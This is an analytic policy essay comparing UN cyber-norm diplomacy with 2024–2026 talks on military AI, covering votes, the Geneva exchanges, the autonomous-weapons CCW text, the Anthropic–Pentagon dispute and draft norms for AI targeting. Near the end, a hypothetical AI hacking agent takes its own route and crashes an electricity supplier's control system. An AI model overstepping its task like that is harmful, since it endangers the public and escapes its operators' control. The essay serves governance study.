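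A second resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems that use AI until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, namely Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Discussing military AI in general has much broader support than making a demand about a particular system.

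Several governments referred to the cyber talks in the committee that day, and drew different lessons from them. Belarus praised the second cyber OEWG's final report as proof that countries can still find common ground, but abstained on military AI because it preferred to use existing bodies. Iran's delegate said that after 25 years of these talks, states still disagreed sharply over how international law applies in cyberspace, so it would be premature to claim that the law fully applies to AI. States do still disagree about this, though Iran has done a good deal to prolong the disagreement.

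The United States treated the two subjects as unrelated. In the same *Explanation of vote*, its delegation was "pleased to join consensus" on the cyber resolution and rejected the one on military AI. The United States has a veto in the cyber forum, which is based on norms it helped write. The Dutch and Korean resolution on military AI asked only for three days of talks, but the United States leads in that technology and has accepted no UN commitments on it comparable to the cyber norms.

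### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Under the mandate quoted by UNODA, delegates were to discuss opportunities, challenges, proposals for norms and next steps, and UN staff were to produce a "written factual summary". Delegates therefore had no report to negotiate or veto, whereas the cyber groups spent much of their time arguing over wording.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the gathering the first of its kind under UN auspices. The subject had become less abstract since the vote because American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many participants worried that such software speeds up decisions so much that officers have little time to exercise judgment, and that the resulting errors could kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

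Participants in the talks proposed remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these, and the United States did not take part.

States came closer to agreeing on procedure. According to Just Security, most wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group, like the two on cyber, as the obvious choice. Several wanted it to have a narrow mandate, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

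### The case for a working group

Just Security recommends a UN open-ended working group (OEWG) that would examine specific aspects of how armed forces use AI and produce recommendations. Its main evidence is that existing talks are scattered. Only the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can vote in its meetings. The REAIM summits are not a UN process and exclude Russia, and the American declaration has stalled. Governments have no permanent forum where all of them can discuss targeting software.

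The essay acknowledges drawbacks, predicting that the current American administration will stay out of any UN process on military AI and warning that governments are tired of working groups. It cites cyber as one example of this fatigue, which is its only reference to the cyber talks. Small delegations already struggle to keep up.

The cyber record supports both sides of the argument. The second cyber OEWG made its clearest progress on the contact directory, a specific project that delegates could finish, which supports the narrow mandate. But the record also supports the claim that an open group can give rules wider authority, since the first cyber OEWG did this for the norms in 2021.

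But the cyber working group started with norms that the United States, Russia and China had already accepted. Delegates new to the talks could endorse an existing agreement, and the great powers had a reason to attend and defend it. A working group on military AI would have the REAIM texts to start from, which Russia calls an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. Some 190 governments would have to negotiate the basic norms together, whereas in the cyber talks a group of twenty agreed on them first.

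### A structured dialogue

The sponsors also had a timing problem. The First Committee would vote in October 2026, but the CCW's parties would not decide the future of the autonomous-weapons talks until their review conference in November. Launching a working group before that decision might duplicate or undercut those talks, but waiting would delay it by a year.

On 30 October the First Committee approved a third Dutch and Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) on the South Korean government's website. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI instead of the working group that many delegations had asked for in Geneva. The name suggests something firmer than informal exchanges but looser than a working group.

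The total was five votes higher than in 2025. The full Assembly must confirm committee votes, but the totals usually change little. The previous year's total rose by one vote at that stage.

### Autonomous weapons: a text by consensus

The autonomous-weapons GGE shares little with the cyber GGEs except its name. All 128 CCW parties can take part, other states and campaigners can attend, and its chair circulated drafts of a text for more than two years. It combined the detailed work of an expert group with a membership closer to that of an open group.

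The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings since 2024. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the contents a week later for the committee preparing the review conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, states agreed on the following elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature":

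- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and some explanation of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life cycle, so that its users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

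That was a substantial result for these talks. The American delegate said an agreed description of the weapons had "long eluded us" and called the report a collective success. Russia and China also welcomed the report.

The group's final negotiations resembled the last week of the second cyber OEWG. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change the parameters of its own mission. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time on modified weapons.

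India said the new elements made the group's eleven earlier guiding principles more concrete, much as the 2021 guidance did for the cyber norms. It also wanted governments to use future meetings to discuss how they apply the elements at home.

The September text is probably the nearest thing military AI has to the cyber norms of 2015. It is not binding, and the United States, Russia and China all helped write it. But it covers only weapons that select and attack targets on their own, not the recommendation software that dominated the discussion in Geneva.

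### The review conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the review conference of 16–20 November to make these elements the basis for formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a news agency report carried by Geo News. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

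The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. States left open whether the accord would be binding.

Accounts of this outcome differed widely. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the effort to set firm rules "ran aground". The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

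The group's new task goes slightly further than the old one. Until September it had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to work on the instrument itself, with a deadline. But the main dispute remains unresolved, because governments that want a treaty and those that want a voluntary text can both accept the word "elaborate". Governments put off their dispute over a cyber treaty in the same way in the 2025 cyber report.

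### Copied, skipped and reversed

The table compares the cyber talks with the talks on military AI as a whole, leaving aside the separate autonomous-weapons track.

| Step | Cyber | Military AI | Compared with cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UN resolution | 1998, asked for states' views, no vote | 2024, asked for states' views, Russia against | Copied, without the consensus |
| Agreement that international law applies | 2013, by consensus of 15 experts | 2024, in a resolution adopted by vote | Moved forward |
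| Small expert groups | Six, from 2004 | None | Skipped |
| Voluntary principles | 2015, inside the UN, with Russia | 2023 and 2024, at summits without Russia | Order reversed |
| UN meeting open to all states | 2019, as a working group | 2026, as informal exchanges | Moved forward, with less authority |
| Negotiated UN report | From 2010 | None; a factual summary instead | Skipped so far |
| Outside organisations | Any state could bar most of them | Took part in the Geneva exchanges | Reversed |
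| Permanent forum | 2026 | None | Not reached |

Because the military AI talks skipped the expert groups, no government can fairly complain, as many did about cyber, that twenty others wrote the rules before it could speak. Researchers and companies also took part from the beginning.

The drawback is that rival states never met in private to work out what they could all accept. Summit organisers can choose whom to invite, and friendly states agree on texts more easily. When the Netherlands and South Korea brought the language of "responsible" use to the UN, Russia and Iran treated it as one side's wording. In the cyber talks, by contrast, Russia had agreed to texts with "responsible State behaviour" in their titles.

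The alignments have also changed. Russia, which wanted a treaty and an open forum for cyber, opposes new binding rules on military AI and is wary of the open forum that others want. The United States, which for years defended voluntary cyber norms at the UN, now rejects a UN role in military AI, even for voluntary texts.

### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The United States told the First Committee in 2025 that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said trying to settle AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty" and would stifle innovation. It pointed out that its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and it welcomed discussions outside the UN with other nations.

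The United States has acted quite differently in the CCW. In September 2026 its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The United States also proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, which it described as a confidence-building measure. It would like the group to clarify existing law and has been much less interested in new prohibitions.

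Russia told the First Committee that the Dutch and Korean text promoted an "exclusively Western approach". It objected that the concept of responsible use introduced criteria not found in humanitarian law, such as whether a system is "trustworthy". It also said the text exaggerated the risks, arguing that AI in weapons can reduce errors. Russia opposed the paragraphs on involving civil society and industry, as it has in the cyber talks.

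In Geneva, Russia said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It suggested holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body of all UN members. Just Security suspects Russia made the suggestion to cause trouble, because earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies in the commission, and the commission could meet only informally. On autonomous weapons, Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

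China voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. On autonomous weapons, it says it favours a binding instrument, but in September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages. China can sound more willing than the other two while they are doing the blocking.

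### Consensus or a vote

The governments that want a UN forum on military AI will have to decide whether it adopts texts by consensus or by vote. Consensus lets the major powers join without risk, since each can block any text it dislikes. With voting, the majority can adopt texts without their agreement.

The cyber talks show why consensus matters. When France accused Russia of hacking in July 2026, it could cite a framework that Russia had endorsed. Nobody could use a text on military AI in that way against a government that had voted against it. The conduct of the states with the most capable systems matters most, and two of those states opposed even the three-day exchanges.

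The need for consensus also held back the autonomous-weapons talks twice in 2026. In September a few delegations got paragraphs removed, and in November the conference could not open formal negotiations, although about three-quarters of the parties wanted binding rules. According to Just Security, many major military states want to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW for this reason. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also prefers to stay in the CCW, warning that a separate forum might split the talks and lose the states that matter.

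Voting has produced stronger language more quickly, for example on humanitarian law in resolution 79/239. The Assembly's Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons also have broad support. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reports a committee vote of 156 to 5 for the 2025 text, and headlined its report on the 2026 vote *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. None of these votes requires a government to change how it uses AI.

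Just Security suggests offering the United States and Russia a framework in which every outcome needs consensus. This might well satisfy Russia, which asked for it, but is less likely to satisfy the United States. The Disarmament Commission already works by consensus, so the United States could have vetoed any recommendation on emerging technologies there, but it opposed even putting the subject on the agenda. Its stated objection is to the UN's involvement, which a veto would not end. A later administration may not share that objection.

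States can also create a group by majority vote and then run it by consensus. The first cyber OEWG began with a divided vote in 2018 and then worked by consensus, and Western governments that had opposed it took part and accepted its report. The sponsors of the military AI resolutions have more than enough votes to start a group the same way.

But in 2018 those opponents had their own expert group and a set of norms to protect from revision. The United States has no comparable stake in a UN forum on military AI and loses little by staying away. It does have a stake in the September text on autonomous weapons, which it praised and helped to write. A forum that started from this text would give the United States more reason to attend, but would also reopen a compromise that many governments, including South Korea, want to keep within the CCW.

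According to Just Security, Austria had been waiting for the November result before deciding whether to seek a separate General Assembly process on autonomous weapons. The 2028 deadline makes a separate process harder to justify for now, because opponents can point to the talks already under way. If the deadline passes without an instrument, the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules can say they gave consensus another chance.

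## Where the comparison between cyber and military AI fails

Governments can borrow the procedures of the cyber talks for military AI fairly safely, because a working group runs in much the same way whatever it discusses. The norms are harder to borrow because they were written mostly for cases in which one government hacks another in peacetime and the victim holds much of the evidence. Military AI differs in both respects and in several others, although some of the differences are smaller than they first appear.

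### Rules for a state's own armed forces

The cyber norms that restrain a state's own hackers concern harm to other countries, such as damage to their power grids or emergency response teams. A breach therefore has a victim with good reason to investigate and complain.

Many of the norms proposed for military AI concern what a government does inside its own ministry, sometimes years before anyone fires a weapon. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, identify the technical parts of the American-led political declaration, which cover design procedures, data sources and documentation, testing throughout a system's life, and safeguards in case it fails. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration. If one of them skips the tests, no foreign government is harmed immediately, and probably none finds out. Sweijs and Romansky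 (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, want rules for the whole chain from production and proliferation to use in battle, but most of that chain is invisible from abroad.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that eight of the eleven cyber norms are also duties to act, several of them domestic, and that states have complied with these better. Self-interest explains much of this, and an army has a similar interest in knowing whether its software works. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Any commander would want to find that fault before fighting a desert war.

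States have less interest in testing military AI when its errors would harm civilians on the other side, or when testing would delay a system the army wants now. The cyber record gives some reason to expect states to carry out tests that help them win, but little reason to expect other governments to notice when a state skips testing.

### Peace and war

The cyber norms are most useful below the threshold of armed conflict, where states dispute what the law forbids. They add little once a war starts, because they do not limit action that the law permits. Yet states said in the 2025 United Nations report that some of them are developing military cyber capabilities. In July 2026 Pakistan asked for a commitment that health care, energy and water be off limits in peace and war, according to a United Nations transcript. That would go further than the existing norm. For energy at least, it would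 also go further than the law, because a power station can be a lawful target.

Military AI matters most in combat, where international humanitarian law already regulates attacks in detail. Sweijs and Romansky describe the view that new norms would only draw attention away from applying that law. A voluntary norm that restates a binding duty could also make the duty look optional.

The legal disputes also differ. In 2017, members of the GGE on autonomous weapons agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to such weapons. The same year, the fifth cyber GGE broke up partly over whether to mention IHL. Agreement was easier in the weapons talks because weapons are already military, so the objection that mentioning IHL would militarise cyberspace had no equivalent there.

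Disagreement over IHL deadlocked the cyber talks, but in talks on military AI the dispute may be over human rights law instead. India did not object to IHL when it voted for the second resolution on military AI, but it abstained on two paragraphs because, it explained, it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India, 2025).

But armies also use AI in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, or recommends doing so. The cyber approach suits this case quite well, since the two sides are not at war and presumably want to avoid it. It suits wartime targeting much less, because the law already requires feasible precautions there. States disagree about how much checking is enough, so they need guidance on this existing duty more than a new norm.

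### What outsiders can see

A hacking operation is secret, but it usually leaves traces on the victim's machines, as the attack on Poland's energy sector did.

Everyone can see the result of a missile strike, and there is often little doubt about who fired. But outsiders cannot tell from the damage whether an analyst or software proposed the target, what confidence score the software gave it, or how long an officer looked at the recommendation. Those records are on the attacker's servers.

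Even the attacker may not know what went wrong. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that modern AI models are partly opaque and that their performance can drift after deployment. They add that software that only advises commanders can still influence a decision to kill. An investigator with full access to the logs might find that an officer accepted a bad recommendation, but not why the software made it.

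Sweijs and Romansky think that secrecy need not rule out verification. They cite a project in which Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and they suggest using open-source reporting. Open sources do reveal a good deal about which systems exist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 publicly documented systems, including Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel, both of which support commanders. But evidence that an army owns a system does not show what the system contributed to a particular strike. Unlike a dismantled warhead, an AI system can also receive a software update after inspectors leave.

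A joint public accusation, like the one European governments made in the Polish case, would do little about AI errors in war, because the state responsible is often easy to identify.

Because a missile strike is visible, a government can rarely blame it on a criminal gang. This makes it easier to apply rules about an attack's results, such as the protection of hospitals. But those rules apply whether or not the attacker used AI, so they do not meet the demand for norms about AI itself.

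### Who gains from restraint

Almost every state depends on computer networks. Tonga told the July session that a volcanic eruption in January 2022 had cut its only submarine cable and left the country isolated for weeks. Its delegate said an attacker could do the same deliberately. Kiribati, whose capital got its first cable only in 2025, called the protection of such infrastructure "existential", according to the United Nations transcript. Large states have more cables but also more to lose. A norm that protects infrastructure therefore has some benefit for every state, including those that hack.

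The benefits of military AI are less evenly spread than those of cyber capabilities. A country with advanced chips, data and AI companies can gain an advantage over its enemies, while a country without them mostly faces a new threat. Just Security observes that states with strong armed forces and advanced AI have seen how well the technology works on the battlefield and are cautious about new law or oppose it.

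These states also make a humanitarian argument. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicts that AI "will reduce unintentional harm during conflict" by giving commanders a better understanding of the situation. If that is right, some limits on AI would lead to more civilian deaths. The prediction may well be right for some systems and wrong for others, but the armies best placed to know rarely publish their systems' error rates.

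Some kinds of military AI are already widespread. The 26 systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list come from nine countries, including Iran, Turkey, Ukraine and Estonia, though 12 are American. The list only gives examples, so it doesn't show any country's share of the world total. Still, its drones and ground vehicles come from a wide range of countries, while all four command systems marked as deployed are American or Israeli. The leading powers will face other countries' drones, so they have some interest in rules for drones but much less in rules for targeting software.

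Mutual vulnerability probably did more to help states agree on the cyber norms in 2015 than to make them comply afterwards. Russia attacked power grids even though it depends on electricity too. The absence of mutual vulnerability from much of military AI is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the leading states will agree to norms. If they did agree, the cyber record gives little reason to expect that they would comply.

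### Companies as witnesses and as contractors

Companies such as Microsoft and ESET supply much of the public evidence about hacking. Their customers are often the victims, who want to know who attacked them. A company that sells targeting software, by contrast, works for the army that uses it. The company may know the software's error rate better than anyone else, but it has commercial and often legal reasons not to disclose it.

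Such a company can try to limit how its customer uses the product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 by two votes to one.

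The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

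One of the limits Anthropic wanted resembles what many governments have sought for years in talks on autonomous weapons. The company tried to get it by negotiating with a customer, which is much quicker than negotiating with more than a hundred states. But on the majority's reasoning, the influence that would let a supplier enforce such a limit also makes the supplier a risk.

Armed forces reasonably worry about relying on software that someone outside the chain of command might alter or withdraw during an operation. Governments expressed a related concern in the UN cyber norm on supply chains, which discourages hidden functions in digital products. A country that buys its military AI abroad has even more reason to worry, because a foreign government may be able to pressure the supplier. But a government that refuses to buy from suppliers who set their own conditions on use also removes one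 of the few outside checks on how it uses military AI.

The case is also evidence that suppliers can inform the public. Because the disagreement became public, outsiders know that the American government refused a specific limit on autonomous weapons, although they did not learn about any particular strike.

Cyber companies are not always neutral witnesses either. In July Russia complained of the "militarization of the private sector", in which large technology developers, including AI developers, present themselves as neutral while working for armies and intelligence agencies. China accused "a certain country" of treating major technology companies as digital defence contractors. According to another United Nations transcript, Estonia, backed by all EU members, objected to the Russian company JSC Positive Technologies taking part in the cyber forum because it believed the company supported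 Russian operations. The Red Cross, without blaming anyone, noted that companies provide similar infrastructure and services to civilians and to warring parties, so an attack on a company can hurt both.

AI companies would still be useful in talks on military AI because they know things about the technology that most delegates do not. But governments would be unwise to rely on them to find and publicise breaches of norms the way cyber security firms do.

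### The missing powers

All five permanent members of the Security Council sat on every cyber GGE, and the reports had authority because rivals had accepted them. The United States now opposes a UN role in military AI but still promotes the cyber norms. In July 2026 its delegation demanded that other states follow them. The delegation did not mention AI in its national statement on threats, although many others did.

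American policy could change, as it did on cyber between 2005 and 2010. Just Security notes that Washington has rejected a UN role but has not rejected the REAIM summits in the same way. EU Cyber Direct's 2023 article *Governance of Disruptive Technologies for International Peace and Security* records that all the permanent members of the Security Council except Russia endorsed the first summit's Call to Action. The United States and China have therefore accepted the same voluntary text on military AI once before, outside the UN.

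The earlier change in US policy on cyber norms is a limited guide to what Washington will do about military AI. That change followed the attacks on Estonia, and the United States relied on computer networks as much as any country. Nothing comparable has yet persuaded Washington that it needs UN rules for a military technology in which it leads. Without US support, a UN text could still guide other governments and the companies that supply them, but it would be of little use for criticising American conduct.

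States that help write norms may still break them, as Russia did with the cyber norms. If the United States signed an AI norm, it would be easier to ask it to explain a strike, but it might still not answer.

### The infrastructure norm, rewritten for targeting

Rewriting a cyber norm makes these differences more concrete. A direct translation of the norm on critical infrastructure for software that recommends targets might read:

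> A state should not conduct or knowingly support attacks on AI-recommended targets that violate its obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its service to the public.

This adds almost nothing. An army that unlawfully bombs a waterworks has broken binding law, whoever or whatever suggested the target. The word "intentionally" also leaves out much of what people fear from such software, which is that it will make mistakes. A more useful norm would address how the army decides:

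> A state should not attack a target recommended by an AI until a person with the authority to refuse has checked the target against information the AI did not use.

Suppose that, during a war, an army's software labels a pumping station a command post because of phone signals coming from it. The officer on duty approves a strike after 20 seconds without looking at anything else, and the bombing leaves 40,000 people without water. This clearly breaches the second draft.

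If the officer had spent ten minutes studying recent drone footage and made the same mistake in good faith, the army would have complied with the norm, but the town would still have no water.

Either the officer or an inspector with access to the army's records could tell the two cases apart. The townspeople could prove that the building was a pumping station, but not how the army had chosen it. Journalists might find an insider willing to talk.

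Outsiders could also calculate the most time officers could have spent on each recommendation. If ten officers each work 12 hours a day and together approve 1,800 recommendations a day, they can spend no more than four minutes on each, on average. But armies seldom publish the staff and approval figures needed for this calculation, and four minutes might be enough for some targets, such as a tank in an open field.

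Even someone with good evidence might struggle to object effectively. The victim's government is at war with the attacker and already accuses it of worse, so other states may discount its complaint. A neutral government has probably suffered no harm and has little evidence of its own. The attacker's allies may have evidence, particularly if they supplied the phone data, but would usually prefer to raise the matter privately. Poland was in a much better position in 2026 because it was at peace, held the technical evidence and had 26 EU partners ready to support it.

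One way to make breaches more visible is to write a norm about what happens after a strike:

> After a strike that harms civilians, a state should say publicly whether AI recommended the target and what check a person made.

Anyone could see whether the army had answered. The 2021 cyber guidance includes a request that states acknowledge a notification, which works in a similar way.

An army could still lie, or refuse to answer on the grounds that it must protect its methods. If it lied, an insider or a leaked record might later contradict it. Honest answers could show enemies which strikes relied on software, and enemies might then try to deceive that software. Armies could reduce this risk by delaying their replies or reporting only totals, but either change would make the answers less useful to the people of the town.

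### When software does the hacking

AI systems that carry out cyber operations fall under both the cyber and military AI debates. In their 2025 report, states called technologies neutral in themselves and said that AI could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. They mentioned AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and stressed the need to protect AI systems and their training data.

A year later, delegations described software that could carry out more of an attack on its own. Citing a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of five countries, Canada said the most advanced models could find flaws autonomously, write code to exploit them and coordinate an operation through several stages. The EU said new models were being used to exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as someone discovered them. France said AI had made attacks faster and easier to scale up but had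 not yet fundamentally changed their nature.

Delegations had different ideas about what the Global Mechanism should do.

| Delegation | What it wanted on AI |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | Consider voluntary norms and safeguards for the most capable models, limits on access to sensitive capabilities, and reports on AI incidents |
| China | Consider global standards and a system for testing large models |
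| France | Study how the framework applies, especially the voluntary norms |
| South Korea | Discuss AI-enabled threats in more depth |
| Estonia | Address AI's effect on cyber threats, but do not negotiate rules on AI governance |
| New Zealand, Israel | Avoid duplicating the work of other forums |

The cyber norms fit hacking by AI better than they fit other military uses of AI. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network acts against another state, often in peacetime, and usually leaves evidence for the victim to examine. The main difficulty is again the word "intentionally". Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to break into a foreign telephone company's network. The agent goes through an electricity supplier's network and crashes the supplier's control system. The agency did not intend any damage and may not have known which route the agent would take. States have not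 settled whether the norm covers unintended disruption of a public service, and this question would matter much more if agents often chose their own routes.

AI may also weaken victims' evidence, as it probably did with one of the data-wiping programs used in Poland. If more attackers use language models to write their code, victims will find it harder to show who attacked them, though they will still be able to show what happened.

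A 2023 EU Cyber Direct article asked why the principle of meaningful human control, long debated for autonomous weapons, should not also apply to autonomous cyber operations. It warned that negotiators in separate forums could produce disconnected rules. It also noted that some EU governments favoured a treaty on autonomous weapons but voluntary norms in cyberspace. Those governments would have to decide which approach to take to autonomous cyber weapons. The article suggested that such weapons could count as lethal autonomous weapons, but an agent that shuts down a bank selects and attacks a target without killing anyone, so "lethal" describes it poorly.

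Human control would also have to take a different form. An agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, and requiring a person to approve each one would remove most of its military value. A commander could instead approve the target in advance, forbid the agent to enter certain networks and keep a way to stop it. These limits would help address the Red Cross's warning in July that AI in cyber operations could lead to indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. They would work only if the agent could recognise a hospital's network from the inside, a problem much like recognising a pumping station from the air.

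Australia told the cyber forum that AI was making it easier for malicious actors to plan physical strikes and choose targets. Colombia and Mexico asked for attention to the security of AI systems themselves, which armies also need to consider. An intruder who tampered with the data behind a targeting system could cause an army to bomb its enemy's pumping station. If the intruder worked for a state and intended this result, that state would arguably have broken the existing cyber norm on infrastructure. But the evidence would be on the army's own computers, so others could learn of the tampering only if the army admitted it.
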